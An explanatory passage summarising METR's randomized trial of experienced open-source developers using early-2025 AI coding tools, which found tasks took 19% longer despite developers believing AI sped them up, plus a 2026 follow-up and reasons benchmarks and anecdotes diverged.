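In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, tested whether people who use AI can judge how much it helps them. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025.

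The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. For a task that would take an hour without AI, they thought they needed 48 minutes but needed about 71. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% longer, but even its lower end was far from what the developers believed.

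A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. Writing less code by hand can make the work feel quicker, and it is easy to underestimate the time spent prompting, waiting and correcting the output. As with Clever Hans, more anecdotes would have repeated the mistake. Random assignment revealed it by providing comparable tasks done without AI.

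The trial seemed to contradict the benchmarks of the time, on which models did well at programming, and the many developers who said AI helped them. METR considered three explanations, each of which could be partly right. The trial might have underestimated what AI could do, for example because the developers had too little practice with the tools. The benchmarks and anecdotes might have overestimated it. Or the trial, benchmarks and anecdotes might all have been roughly accurate about different kinds of work.

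The last explanation accounts for much of the conflict. Benchmarks usually set self-contained tasks, let the model work alone and accept code that passes automatic tests. METR's developers knew their large projects very well, and their code also had to meet standards for style, documentation and testing. A model could pass many benchmark tasks and still slow such people down, while saving hours for a beginner or someone writing a small program from scratch. But this explanation can't account for why METR's developers misjudged how AI affected their own tasks, so at least some of the anecdotes must have been too favourable.

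METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers returning from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI, so the tasks for which AI was most useful were the most likely to be missing from the trial.
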